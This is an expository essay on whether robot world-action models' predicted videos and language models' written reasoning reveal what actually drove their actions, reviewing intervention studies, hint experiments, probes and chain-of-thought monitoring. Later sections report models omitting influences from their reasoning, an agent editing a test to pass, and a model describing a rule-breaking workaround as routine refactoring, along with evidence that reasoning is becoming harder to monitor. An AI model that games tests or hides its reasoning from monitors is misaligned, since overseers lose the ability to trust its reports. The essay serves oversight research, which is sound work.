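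Schut and colleagues had to write that explanation themselves, because their method produces example positions but no description. They tested whether four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, could learn the concepts from the examples. Before seeing AlphaZero's solutions, the four found its move in 13 of 52 puzzles. After studying the solutions, they found it in 24 of 51 new ones. Their results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts and got worse on 2. The researchers call this a proof of concept and accept that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Even if the players did learn the concepts, they are among the best in the world, and a person watching a household robot has no comparable training.

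### Rejected options in writing

A single sentence can identify a rejected alternative, state its advantage and give the reason for rejecting it, as in "The other dry route is quicker, but it passes the child." The reader doesn't need a list of candidates or a table of scores. Text can also mention options that no planner simulated, such as waiting until the child has gone.

Naming an option doesn't show that the model weighed it, however. Language models learn from a great deal of writing in which people go through the alternatives before they choose, so a model may produce a rejected option because such passages usually contain one. Yu's algebra works just as well with text in place of video. A model that perfectly imitated people's written reasoning and choices would make each choice as often as they did, and would write down their rejected options along the way. (Further training that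 rewards good results would take a model outside this argument.)

The text may also leave out the option that came closest to being chosen. A robot might write only about the short route, even though it would have taken the third route if the penalty for the child had been slightly lower. A rejected candidate with a score in a planner's log is part of the calculation that selected the action, whereas a rejected option in a chain of thought is a statement about the choice, and it takes an experiment to find out whether the agent weighed that option at all.

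## Whether the rendered future guided the action

Suppose a robot renders a future in which its gripper takes a cup by the rim, and then takes the cup by the rim. The picture helps explain the movement only if it shows what the robot's latent state contained and the action depended on that predicted future. Either condition can fail alone. The decoder may draw a rim grip when the latent state represents a handle grip, or it may accurately draw a predicted future that had no effect on the arm.

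### From latent state to picture

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) divides an image-producing world model into three stages: an encoder, a network that predicts the next latent state, and a decoder. Each learns from a limited range of situations and can fail independently outside that range. Errors also carry forward. If the encoder misses a glass, the glass will be missing from every later frame, and a viewer can't tell from the frames which stage caused the error.

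One partial remedy is to measure how well the decoder draws real scenes before trusting its pictures of predicted ones. *LePlanner* (2026) describes a controller that plans with lists of 192 numbers. Its designers trained a separate decoder for each environment, purely for inspection. In TwoRooms, a simple environment, the decoder almost perfectly reproduced frames it had never seen, so a strange-looking prediction there probably comes from the world model. In PushT, where the task is to push a T-shaped block into place, the decoder was only 3.7 times better than drawing the average image every time. The designers consider this good enough to locate the block but warn against treating blur as evidence about the model.

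Decoders can also add details. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) trained a decoder on an already trained model. In a simulated lifting task with distractor blocks, the predicted frames either left the distractors out or misplaced them, and the paper suggests that the decoder made up the misplaced ones. A viewer might have concluded that the robot was tracking a block that its latent state barely represented. MuZero's decoder had the opposite fault in Breakout, where it failed to draw a ball that the agent was presumably tracking.

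World-action models built on video generators should have less trouble with this, because many of them predict the future in the compressed format of a pretrained video network, which is designed to be decoded into pixels. It is harder to tell whether their actions depend on the predicted future at all.

### Why a match is not enough

In February 2026, Ye and colleagues reported that most of DreamZero's failures came from errors in the generated video. They wrote that the robot "faithfully executes whatever trajectory the video predicts". Its movements matched the video even when it performed badly, and the researchers concluded that a better video model would directly improve the robot's performance.

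The video may have guided the action, but a match between them can't establish that, because two robots could produce the same match in different ways. In the first, the video network determines the grip and the arm copies the video. In the second, an internal signal determines the grip and is sent separately to the video network and the arm. If each robot grips the handle in about 70 of every 100 runs and the rim in the other 30, their records will look the same, with every video matching the grip that follows. When the internal signal is wrong, the video and the movement are wrong in the same way, so the second robot also appears to carry out its video's mistakes. To tell the robots apart, an experimenter has to swap the video.

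Because DreamZero produces its video and actions together, the half-formed action may also shape the video. Ye and colleagues trained a faster version, DreamZero-Flash, to produce clean actions while the video is still mostly noise. It removes the noise in one step instead of four, which cuts the time per block of actions from about 350 to 150 milliseconds, and they report little loss of performance. This suggests that the arm does not need a finished video.

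Mismatches between video and movement are hard to interpret too. In one example from *EVO-WAM* (2026), a simulated robot had to put a blue stapler on a scale. The generated video showed the stapler reaching the scale, but when the researchers executed the actions that came with the video, the gripper moved towards the scale and left the stapler on the table. The video may still have guided the arm, since a robot can be guided by a plan and fail to carry it out.

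Such mismatches can grow during training. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) compared 100 pairs of predictions at each of four points in a world-action model's training. Each pair consisted of the model's own video and a separate world model's forecast of what the accompanying actions would do. An automatic classifier judged whether the last frames showed the task completed. Between the first and last points, the share of the model's own videos that showed success rose from 18% to 50%, while the share of forecasts that did stayed between 6% and 13%. Both figures come from model predictions rather than robot trials, but the same classifier judged both.

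Some researchers judge a robot by scoring how well its predicted future fits its actions. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) reports that successful attempts usually score higher than failures, but that the pattern reverses in some tasks, such as turning on a tap. In those failures, the prediction is accurate only because it shows a scene that hardly changes and the robot achieves hardly anything. The GreenWAM team found that 85% of attempts in altered scenes succeeded when the model's predictions were most accurate, and 27% when they were least accurate. However, an unfamiliar scene could spoil the prediction and the movement independently.

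### Leaving the future out

A more direct approach is to remove the generated future and see how the robot's performance changes. In March 2026, Yuan and colleagues did this with four versions of one model, all built on the same pretrained video generator. The first generated video and actions together, and the second generated the video before the actions. The third, the standard Fast-WAM, generates no video when it acts. The fourth was not trained on video prediction for the robot's tasks.

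They tested all four on RoboTwin, a set of more than 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, with 100 trials per task in tidy scenes and 100 in randomised ones:

| Version | Average success on RoboTwin |
|---|---|
| Video and actions together | 90.6% |
| Video first, then actions | 91.3% |
| Video in training only (Fast-WAM) | 91.8% |
| No video training | 83.8% |

The robot performed just as well when it skipped video prediction while acting, but its performance fell by eight points when video prediction was left out of training. Yuan and colleagues suggest that predicting video may help mainly by teaching the network to represent scenes better.

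This result shows that a robot can do well on these tasks without generating a future, but robots that do generate one may still be guided by it. The test scenes also resembled the training data, which included 25,000 demonstrations in randomised scenes.

In *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) followed Fast-WAM's design and training settings to compare two versions of a model, including under less familiar conditions. The part of the network that chooses actions could read the slots reserved for future frames in one version but not in the other, where the robot acted without generating those frames. They tested both versions on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera position, lighting, background, layout and other conditions.

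| Test | Success when generating the future | Success when skipping it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Changed conditions | 67.7% | 53.8% |
| Only 10 demonstrations per task | 97.0% | 88.5% |
| New tasks, no data | 6.3% | 2.1% |
| New tasks, with video but no recorded actions | 69.9% | 5.9% |

The two versions perform almost equally on familiar tasks, as in Yuan and colleagues' results, but differ on less familiar ones. The gap is largest in the last row, where both robots' video networks had trained on recordings of the new task but neither robot had any examples of the movements. Only the robot that could read the future slots could turn what its video network had learned into action.

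A further experiment weakens this evidence for the generated video. The researchers took the version that generates the future and, without retraining it, stopped its video network after the first of ten passes. During that pass, the slots for future frames contain only random noise. In one group of LIBERO tasks, it still beat the version without a future by 8.2 to 89.8 points, depending on the test. The other nine passes, which turn the noise into a clear video, added at most 1.8 points and slightly lowered success in the test with changed conditions.

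Almost all of the benefit therefore comes from preparing to predict the future rather than from finishing the prediction. To start removing the noise, the video network has to combine the camera image and the instruction into an estimate of what belongs in the empty slots, and the part that chooses actions reads the internal signals from this work. The noise also matters, because the network learned to work on noisy video. In versions trained with zeros or adjustable placeholders in the slots instead, success under changed conditions fell from 87.5% to 65.3% and 59.8% respectively, and success on new tasks with video fell from 97.2% to about 10%.

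Zhou and colleagues built a robot policy, Simple-WAM, that always acts after one pass over noise. Under changed conditions it succeeded in 79.5% of trials, compared with 67.7% for the version that generates a full video. They suggest that an unfamiliar camera angle or background corrupts a generated future but not one left as noise. Simple-WAM's future would look like television static if it were rendered when the robot chose its movement. An engineer could run the remaining passes to get a clear video, but the robot would have chosen its movement without that video.

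However, success rates measure only whether the robot succeeds, so they reveal little about its reasons. If a robot took the cup by the handle after ten passes and by the rim after one, both attempts would count as successes. The experiment shows that finishing the video rarely changes whether the robot succeeds, but the video might still affect how the robot does the task.

In November, *iWAM* reported an even larger gap for policies trained on DROID, a large, varied collection of demonstrations on real robot arms, and tested on tasks in unfamiliar places. A policy that generated the video first succeeded in 96.7% of simulated trials, against 9.2% for Fast-WAM. On real robots the figures were 80.0% and 13.3%. On LIBERO-PRO, another set of altered tabletop tasks, the gap was only 51.6% to 44.5%, and it was smaller still when the video and action networks were trained separately. The benefit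 of generating the video first thus seems to depend heavily on how varied the training data are and how far the test departs from them.

iWAM also keeps most of the benefit without generating the video, but it differs from Simple-WAM in how it chooses the starting noise during training. In this type of generator, the image, the instruction and the starting noise together determine the video. Simple-WAM draws its noise at random, so a demonstration of gripping the handle may be paired with noise that would have led to a video of gripping the rim. iWAM reports that random pairing works poorly on varied data. In training, it runs the process backwards from the demonstrated video to the matching noise, so that the noise carries information about which future is coming.

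If an engineer finished the video from the noise that iWAM had used, the result should show the kind of future that iWAM had learned to pair with its action, even though the robot never generated that video. A video finished from Simple-WAM's random noise is less closely connected to the robot's movement.

### A frame from three seconds ahead

The strongest case for explicit foresight comes from a robot that predicts further ahead. *GlanceWAM* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that generates a single latent frame showing the scene about three seconds later. The policy generates this frame before choosing its movements, so the movements can't have shaped it, and uses the same frame for about four successive blocks of actions.

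In August 2026 the team reported tests on 24 simulated kitchen tasks, in kitchens that the robot hadn't seen. GlanceWAM succeeded in 72.2% of 1,200 attempts. A version with the same video training and data but no predicted frame succeeded in 64.4%. Success was higher when the predicted frame was 3 seconds ahead (71.6%) than when it was 1.4 seconds ahead (66.3%). A scene barely changes during one block of actions, so a picture of the scene at the end of the block contains little that the camera image doesn't.

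The team then replaced the frame with zeros in a trained robot. Success fell from 71.5% to 61.6%, below that of the version that never had a frame. The robot had come to rely on something in that input, but a blank frame, like a scrambled one, may simply disrupt the robot.

Two further tests are more informative. In one, the researchers gave the robot the correct frame but labeled it as showing a moment just one frame ahead. Success fell to 61.8%, about as low as with no frame, so the correct frame helped little when its timing was wrong. In the other, they overwrote small patches of the predicted frame with the matching patches of the current scene and measured how much the action changed. The action changed most when the overwritten patches showed an interaction, such as the gripper meeting the edge of a cabinet door. This test covered only 12 situations, but it is good evidence that the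 location of a predicted event guided the arm.

Fine detail mattered much less. The team generated the frame in between 1 and 30 steps, which visibly changed its sharpness, but success varied by no more than 1.9 points. They conclude that the policy uses the frame's broad layout. On a real robot, GlanceWAM did worse than π0.5, a leading policy that acts without generated video, at picking up a cube 3 centimetres wide. The cube covered only one or two cells of the latent image, too few to guide a grasp to the millimetre, so the robot had to rely on its live cameras for that precision.

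### Corrupting and reversing the future

Tang, Wang and colleagues, a team led by Samsung researchers, intervened more systematically in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (September 2026). They first trained six designs within one framework, including two matched pairs that differed in whether the action part could read the generated future. On LIBERO-Plus, the designs with access scored 16.1 and 14.9 points higher. On RoboCasa-GR1, a set of familiar tabletop tasks for a simulated humanoid, they scored 2.3 and 4.0 points lower.

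The researchers note that comparing separately trained models can't show whether the future affects the action in any one of them. So they altered the future in the two designs with access to it while the robots were acting. In these models, the future occupies two slots, one for an earlier stretch and one for a later stretch. The researchers didn't change the current camera frame, which has its own slot.

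To corrupt the content, they mixed each future slot with a fixed pattern of noise, at strengths of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.50. They kept the average and spread of the values the same, so that the robot wouldn't react merely to unusually large or small numbers. To disturb the order, they swapped the two slots for the last quarter, the last half or the whole of the noise-removal process. The strongest version of each gave these results:

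| Change to the future | Conditions | Change in predicted actions | Fall in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content corrupted | familiar and shifted | under 1% | none of note |
| Order reversed | familiar | 2.3–2.4% | 6.1–11.1 points |
| Order reversed | shifted | 12.8–14.4% | 24.2–32.4 points |

This shows that the generated future affects the action in these two designs, and that it matters more in unfamiliar surroundings. A match between video and movement could not show that. On familiar tasks, changing the actions by little more than 2% was enough to make 6 to 11 attempts in every 100 fail.

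Tang and colleagues conclude that the policies rely mainly on how the future is organised in time and not on its exact content. The reliance on timing fits GlanceWAM's failure when it was given the right frame with the wrong time. The claim about content needs some care, because mixing a latent image with noise at a strength of 0.5 leaves much of the original in place, probably including the rough position of the gripper and the cup. Training on futures at many noise levels also helps models of this kind tolerate noise. The test shows that the action doesn't depend on the fine detail that noise destroys, but leaves open whether the action depends on which grip the video shows.

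Reversal also changes what each slot shows, because the slot for the earlier stretch now holds a clear picture of the later one, and vice versa. If the cup should be on the table at first and on the shelf at the end, the robot gets a clear but false picture in both places. Perhaps the policies tolerate a degraded picture of the right scene but do worse with a clear picture of the wrong one, which would mean that content matters after all. The fall in success also doesn't show that the robots followed the reversed future, for instance by trying to take the cup off the shelf.

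The result is a reason to treat the sequence of events in a rendered future differently from its fine details. Suppose the frames show the gripper lifting the cup, passing 12 millimetres from a glass and then reaching the shelf. It is reasonable to think that the sequence of lifting, passing and placing guided the arm, but not that the 12-millimetre gap did. If noise can hide the gap in the predicted frames without changing the arm's path, the robot didn't choose that path because of the gap in those frames. It may still have been avoiding the glass, because it could also see the glass in the camera image, which the experimenters didn't alter. The predicted frames would then show a real reason for the path, even though the robot didn't get that reason from them.

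The interventions took place in simulation with models of moderate size, and Tang and colleagues say larger models might behave differently. On real robot data, they compared predicted actions with recorded ones, without running a robot. A design that interleaves video and actions predicted 53.8% of action values to within a narrow margin of the recorded ones, compared with 51.8% for a design that keeps video and actions separate.

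### Predictions that the action doesn't use

A network can contain an accurate prediction and still act without using it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues showed this with Fast-WAM in *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (November 2026). They first measured how well the network's internal signals predicted the coming change in the scene, using a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates a quantity from those signals. Training on video improved the prediction, and the improvement was larger in deeper layers. Fast-WAM therefore holds information about the future even though it generates no video when it acts.

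Next, they erased that information. They isolated the part of the coming change that the robot's action and pose didn't explain, and found the directions in the network's signals that carried it. They removed those directions from what the action part of the model could read, four layers at a time, and left the video network unchanged. For comparison, they erased the same number of random directions. They also measured how much the action normally varies when the model starts from different noise.

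Erasing information about the future from Fast-WAM changed its actions about as little as erasing random directions did, and less than drawing new noise did. The researchers then added connecting layers, less than 0.6% of the network's size, to pass predictive signals to the part that produces actions. In the resulting model, RelayWAM, the same erasure changed the actions markedly, with most of the effect between layers 12 and 20.

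The connecting layers also made video training more effective. On LIBERO-Plus, video training raised success from 46.3% to 51.5% without the layers and from 56.4% to 72.0% with them. In a test where a real robot arm picked apples under coloured lights, Fast-WAM succeeded in 15% of 20 trials and RelayWAM in 70%.

A good decoder trained on Fast-WAM's deeper layers might draw a reasonable forecast that reflects what the network had computed, yet most of that forecast would have had little influence on the arm. This conclusion is uncertain because the method removes only information that a linear formula can read, and the action part might use the future in a more complicated form. The method also deliberately leaves in whatever the robot's own movement explains, which may be the part of the future that matters most to a grip.

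Wang, Zhang and colleagues traced which parts of the image each kind of training relied on. Action training relied mainly on the gripper and the object it was handling, while video training used the whole scene, including the background. Much of what appears in a rendered frame is there because a video model has to account for every pixel. However, *Making Foresight Actionable* (2026) reports that disturbing the model's internal signals for irrelevant background regions changed the robot's actions. A viewer can therefore give weight to a detail that had no effect on the robot's action, or overlook a patch of wall that did.

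Planners have this problem too. Cosmos Policy chooses between actions by estimating the value of their predicted results. *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026) compared ways of telling better candidate actions from worse ones when the candidates differed only slightly. Across eleven conditions in simulated kitchens, a linear probe of the imagined future had an average correlation of 0.19 with the actual results, compared with 0.15 for a probe of the real future and 0.01 for the model's own value estimate. These correlations are weak, although the probe of the imagined future reached 0.54 for turning on a microwave. They suggest that the imagined future contains some information about which action will work, and that the value estimate loses it. An observer might therefore see in the frames a good reason to prefer one action, even though the score that determined the choice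 hardly reflected that reason.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks. Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues found a benefit from generating a future on tasks close to the training data. The benefits appear with new camera angles, unfamiliar places and new tasks. A robot that has practised a movement many times can go straight from the camera image to the action, so it may not need its rendered future to choose the action, even if that future is accurate.

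Architecture accounts for some of the rest. GlanceWAM's predicted frame shows a destination three seconds away, while Fast-WAM's relatives predict only the period covered by the next block of actions. The action part also needs access to the predicted future, and RelayWAM shows that even access to the right layers may not be enough without a suitable connection. RelayWAM and Simple-WAM also do better under changed conditions than comparable models that generate full videos. A robot in unfamiliar conditions thus benefits from predictive information in a form that its action part can use, whether or not that form is a picture.

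The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. On LIBERO-Plus, Zhou and colleagues measured an advantage of 14 points for generating the future. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested the same two designs on the same tasks and found an advantage of less than 8 points (59.1% against 51.5% success). Differences in training runs or settings could easily account for the discrepancy.

The result also depends on how the future is altered. GlanceWAM lost about ten points when zeros replaced its future, while Tang and colleagues' robots lost almost nothing when theirs became noisy. These results are compatible because zeros remove the rough layout that noise partly preserves. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of the two also suggests that zeros are a far less natural input for a network that has learned to clean up noisy video.

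The most informative test would be to replace the robot's rendered future with a clear video of the other grip. None of the interventions described here did this, though GlanceWAM's overwritten patches come closest. Until researchers try the full swap on a given robot, its rendered future is better evidence of roughly where and in what order the robot was going to act than of which visible details caused those actions.

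### Images within written reasoning

Some models that answer questions about pictures include images in their written reasoning. They write a few sentences, zoom in on part of the picture, add the enlarged crop to their reasoning and continue. The crops are pieces of the input, not predictions, so they aren't direct evidence about imagined futures. But they raise the similar question of whether the model used what the crop shows, as a reader would naturally assume.

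Liu, Pan and colleagues tested this assumption on two such models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (October 2025). They replaced each crop with one from the wrong part of the picture, left the text unchanged and checked whether the final answer was still correct. Separately, they kept the crops and had GPT-4o insert mistakes into the text.

On V* Bench, which asks about small objects in large pictures, the wrong crops lowered accuracy by 1.1 points for DeepEyes and 1.6 for Pixel-Reasoner. The mistakes in the text lowered it by 13.1 and 8.2 points. On each of two sets of even larger pictures, the wrong crops changed each model's average accuracy by less than one point. None of the crops' effects was statistically significant.

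The models still had the whole original picture, so they might have found the answer there after receiving a useless crop. A robot with a corrupted future can likewise rely on its camera. Liu and colleagues also measured only changes in accuracy, which would understate how many answers changed if a wrong crop spoiled some and happened to correct others.

The researchers attribute this to training, which had rewarded the models for including crops whether or not the crops showed anything useful. A model could therefore zoom in on an irrelevant spot and work out the answer in the text. To change this, the researchers trained a model with an extra reward for small crops that were sufficient on their own to answer the question. Wrong crops lowered this model's accuracy on V* Bench by a statistically significant 3.7 points, but mistakes in the text lowered it by 17.8.

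## Whether the written reasoning guided the action

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, mistakes in the text harmed the results far more than wrong crops did, so the text had some influence on the actions. But text can influence an action and still give the wrong reason for it, as when the robot followed its own sentence about the handle regardless of which way the cup was turned.

Researchers have three main ways to test whether written reasoning guided a model's answer. They add something to the input that is likely to sway the model and check whether the reasoning mentions it. They cut the reasoning short or alter it and see whether the answer changes. They also examine the network's internal signals to find out whether the model had settled on an answer before it wrote one down. Most of this work uses language models and multiple-choice questions, because a changed answer is easy to count.

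### Planted hints

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 a few solved multiple-choice examples before the real question, and reordered the options in the examples so that the correct one was always A. Both models then leaned towards A on the real question too. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy on a set of 13 tasks by as much as 36%. The models wrote plausible step-by-step arguments for their wrong answers and almost never mentioned the pattern.

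This test changes the factor itself, as turning the cup does. If a model answers B without the pattern and A with it, the pattern was a reason for its answer, and an argument that omits it is unfaithful.

Those models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt asked them to. Newer reasoning models go through further training in which they write at length and are rewarded when the final answer is right. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these models, Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They asked each question once on its own and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. When the hint led a model to switch to the hinted option, Claude's written reasoning acknowledged using the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

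In about three out of four cases where a hint changed Claude's answer, the written reasoning gave no sign of it. The figure covers only questions where a hint changed the answer, and reasoning that omits the hint may be accurate about everything else, so the figure doesn't mean that three-quarters of Claude's reasoning was false. A model's answers also vary from one run to the next, so some switches happen by chance, and researchers have to allow for these before they conclude that the reasoning left something out.

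### Cutting and editing the text

Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 by writing that 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and the total is 408. An experimenter can stop the text after the first step and ask for the answer. If the model still gives 408, it didn't need to write the rest. The experimenter can also change the 68 to 78 and let the model continue. An answer of 418 shows that the model used the written number. An answer of 408 is harder to interpret, because the model may have either ignored the text or noticed the mistake.

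Lanham, Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, ran both kinds of test in 2023 for *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The models' answers depended heavily on the written reasoning in some tasks, while in others the models mostly ignored it. On most tasks, larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning.

Editing the written reasoning shows whether it affects the answer, but not whether it is complete. We can tell from the answer 418 that the model relied on its written sum, but not why it was multiplying by 24. A model could also follow its written argument closely even though a professor's opinion determined which argument it wrote, in which case it would pass the editing test but fail the hint test.

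### Answers settled early

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the moment when a model settles on its answer. They tested two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps.

Boppana and colleagues tried to predict the model's final answer at many points in each text, using three methods. The first was a probe, a small network trained to predict the answer from the model's internal signals up to that point. The second, forced answering, cut the text off there and made the model choose. The third was a monitor, a separate language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) that read the text so far and reported which answer, if any, the model had committed to. If the probe can predict the answer long before the monitor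 can, the model is writing as though it were undecided when it isn't. The researchers call such text performative.

One recall question was about what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with over 90% confidence before the model had written anything. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, during which the probe's confidence didn't change.

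To measure this across many questions, the researchers compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose as the text went on. A difference near 0 means the two rose at similar rates, so the text revealed the answer about as fast as the model reached it.

| Model | Difference on recall questions | Difference on hard science questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
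| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

DeepSeek-R1 seems to have computed its answers to the hard questions as it wrote. The contrast with easier questions is weaker for GPT-OSS, which apparently had reached many of its answers early even on the hard set.

Some of the written reasoning on easy questions was also genuine. In a question about Python 3, DeepSeek-R1 at first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2. At its 38th step, it wrote about the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer. Signs of reconsideration, such as backtracking or a sudden realisation, were less than half as frequent in texts where the probe's confidence was high throughout (0.020 per step, against 0.045). A "wait" in the text is therefore some evidence of real uncertainty. It is unclear whether the written doubt changes the model's answer or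 only reports the change. On the recall questions, DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations tended to follow an internal shift, while GPT-OSS's tended to precede one, but these patterns depended on how wide a stretch of text the researchers examined.

"Theater" is arguably too strong a word for some of this, because someone who knows an answer at once can still write down the correct grounds for it afterward. An early answer shows only that the model didn't need the rest of the text to reach it. That narrower claim is well supported. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 on recall questions as soon as the probe was 95% confident, the model kept 97% of its accuracy and wrote 68% less text.

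Chen and colleagues found that models acknowledged hints less often on GPQA than on the easier MMLU, whereas Boppana and colleagues found more genuine reasoning on GPQA. These results seem to conflict, but they can both be right, because a hint makes a hard question easy. A model that has been given the answer by a professor no longer needs to work it out, and any reasoning about chemistry it then writes may not affect its answer.

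### Unfaithful but still useful

Monitorability is different from faithfulness. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Written reasoning is monitorable for a particular behaviour if a reader can use it to detect that behaviour.

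Suppose a programming agent has to make a failing program pass its tests. It writes "the quickest fix is to change the test" and then changes the test. An observer who reads that sentence can catch the agent cheating, whether the sentence caused the edit or the agent had already decided on it. A text could also faithfully record every step that led to an action but be of little use to an observer because its shorthand was too compressed for anyone to follow.

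OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model that OpenAI released in September, contains a large test of monitorability. It uses evaluations that Guan and colleagues developed in 2025. One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. Some questions concern whether a hint or another change in the situation affected the answer. Others concern the method, such as which theorem the model used in a proof. The rest concern a property of the result, such as whether a program gets round its tests instead of solving the problem.

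The score is the product of two rates. A monitor that detects 80% of the cases where the property is present and clears 90% of the others scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no cases.

OpenAI compared monitors that could read only the reasoning, only the actions and final outputs, or everything. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and outputs, and they generally did better still when the reasoning was longer. This is the best argument for reading the reasoning even though, as the hint experiments show, models often leave out what influenced them.

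Actions aren't enough to reveal a model's reasons. In OpenAI's example, a model that does badly on a test gives much the same answers whether it lacked the ability or underperformed on purpose. The two bombers raised the same difficulty, since their raids looked identical. Written reasoning can show which explanation applies if the model writes something about it.

### When a task is too hard to do without writing

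*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives a further argument for trusting written reasoning, based on how language models work. Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, for the latest piece of text and all earlier ones. Information therefore moves only upwards until the top layer produces the next piece of text. That piece goes back in at the bottom, and the model can build on it.

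Suppose a model has 60 layers and each performs one step of a calculation. If a problem takes 200 steps, each needing the result of the one before, and there is no shortcut, the model can't finish it in one pass through the layers. It has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so editing one of those results should change the answer.

Korbak and colleagues were considering dangerous tasks such as sophisticated cyberattacks, which take a great deal of planning. They expected that an AI system capable of such an attack would have to do much of the planning in writing. Boppana and colleagues' results fit this argument fairly well. DeepSeek-R1's text tracked its progress much more closely on the hard questions, where it needed to write, than on the easy ones. A much smaller version of the model needed to write even on the recall questions. Its probe's accuracy began near chance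 and rose steeply only in the second half of the text.

However, this argument applies only to the steps of a long calculation, and many reasons don't require one. A model can lean towards option A because the earlier answers were all A, or defer to a professor, without a long chain of steps, so it has no need to write about either reason. It doesn't need to write about its motives either. An agent planning a complicated delivery route in writing has to keep track of the stops, but it doesn't have to write down why it prefers one customer to another. When an agent has to work out a plan in writing, an observer can expect to find the plan in the text, but the preference behind it may be missing.

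The argument also does not guarantee that people can read the text, since a model could in principle write its intermediate results in a private code. OpenAI has seen no evidence of this in Astra. AISI, which tested the model before its release, found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than its predecessors and uses more phrases whose meaning is unclear, although people could generally follow the text.

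### How much Astra can do without writing

The necessity argument also depends on where the limit lies, and during 2026 the limit moved a long way. AISI estimates it with problems from mathematics competitions. It makes a model answer at once, without writing any steps, and finds the level of difficulty at which the model is right half the time. It expresses that level as the time that people would need for the problem. (The model itself answers in moments.)

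For the system card, AISI put Astra at 30.9 minutes and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 3.6 minutes. It warned that Astra's figure might be too high if some of the problems had been in the training data. AISI published a longer report on 2 December 2026. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026), Astra could now solve problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got beyond about 6 minutes.

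These are estimates of difficulty in one subject, but the jump is large. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used 43 sets of tasks from many fields and found that the limit was about three minutes for GPT-5.5 and had doubled roughly every year since 2019. At that pace, going from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes, a little over three doublings, would have taken about three years.

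The model's control over its own text has also changed, and text is better evidence if the model can't easily shape it to suit an instruction. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought. It measures this with tasks that pair an ordinary question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or writing only in lower case. Among texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens (the small pieces in which a model writes), GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%.

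In one of OpenAI's examples, models were asked which official people had called the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol discussed the official anyway. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near a window, then gave the right answer. A reader could not have learned from that text how Astra reached the answer. Astra was following an instruction, and AISI's December findings on control also come from tests with explicit instructions, so neither shows how often a model would shape its reasoning unasked. Control is also much harder to keep up over long texts.

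The system card reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Most of the decrease occurs because Astra writes less. Its texts are shorter, more of them are empty or nearly empty, and they often lack the evidence the monitor needs. When OpenAI compared texts of the same length, much of the gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol closed.

In two of the evaluations, the gap didn't close even for longer texts. One of them asks health questions and includes a patient's opinion. OpenAI found that a change it had introduced shifted Astra's answers, while the reasoning gave grounds that looked independent of that change. Turpin and colleagues had found the same fault three years earlier in far less capable models. Astra's final answers to the same questions acknowledged the influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. Someone who read only those answers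 might therefore have learned a reason that the written reasoning omitted.

Written reasoning can also describe an action less frankly. In coding tasks that a model could complete only by breaking a rule, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to write openly about getting round the constraint, while Astra often described the same workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code into modules. OpenAI doesn't regard this as proof of deliberate concealment, but a monitor still has to recognise the act behind the milder description, much as Anscombe's observer has to know which description of the pumping matters.

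OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't reward or penalise the content of Astra's reasoning to any significant extent, so direct pressure on the text is an unlikely explanation. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines other possible causes. Models that predict text better before any further training can do more without written reasoning, as can models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on material written by other models can both increase a model's control over its reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges that working without written reasoning and controlling that reasoning are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but it expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's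 December report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) also conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

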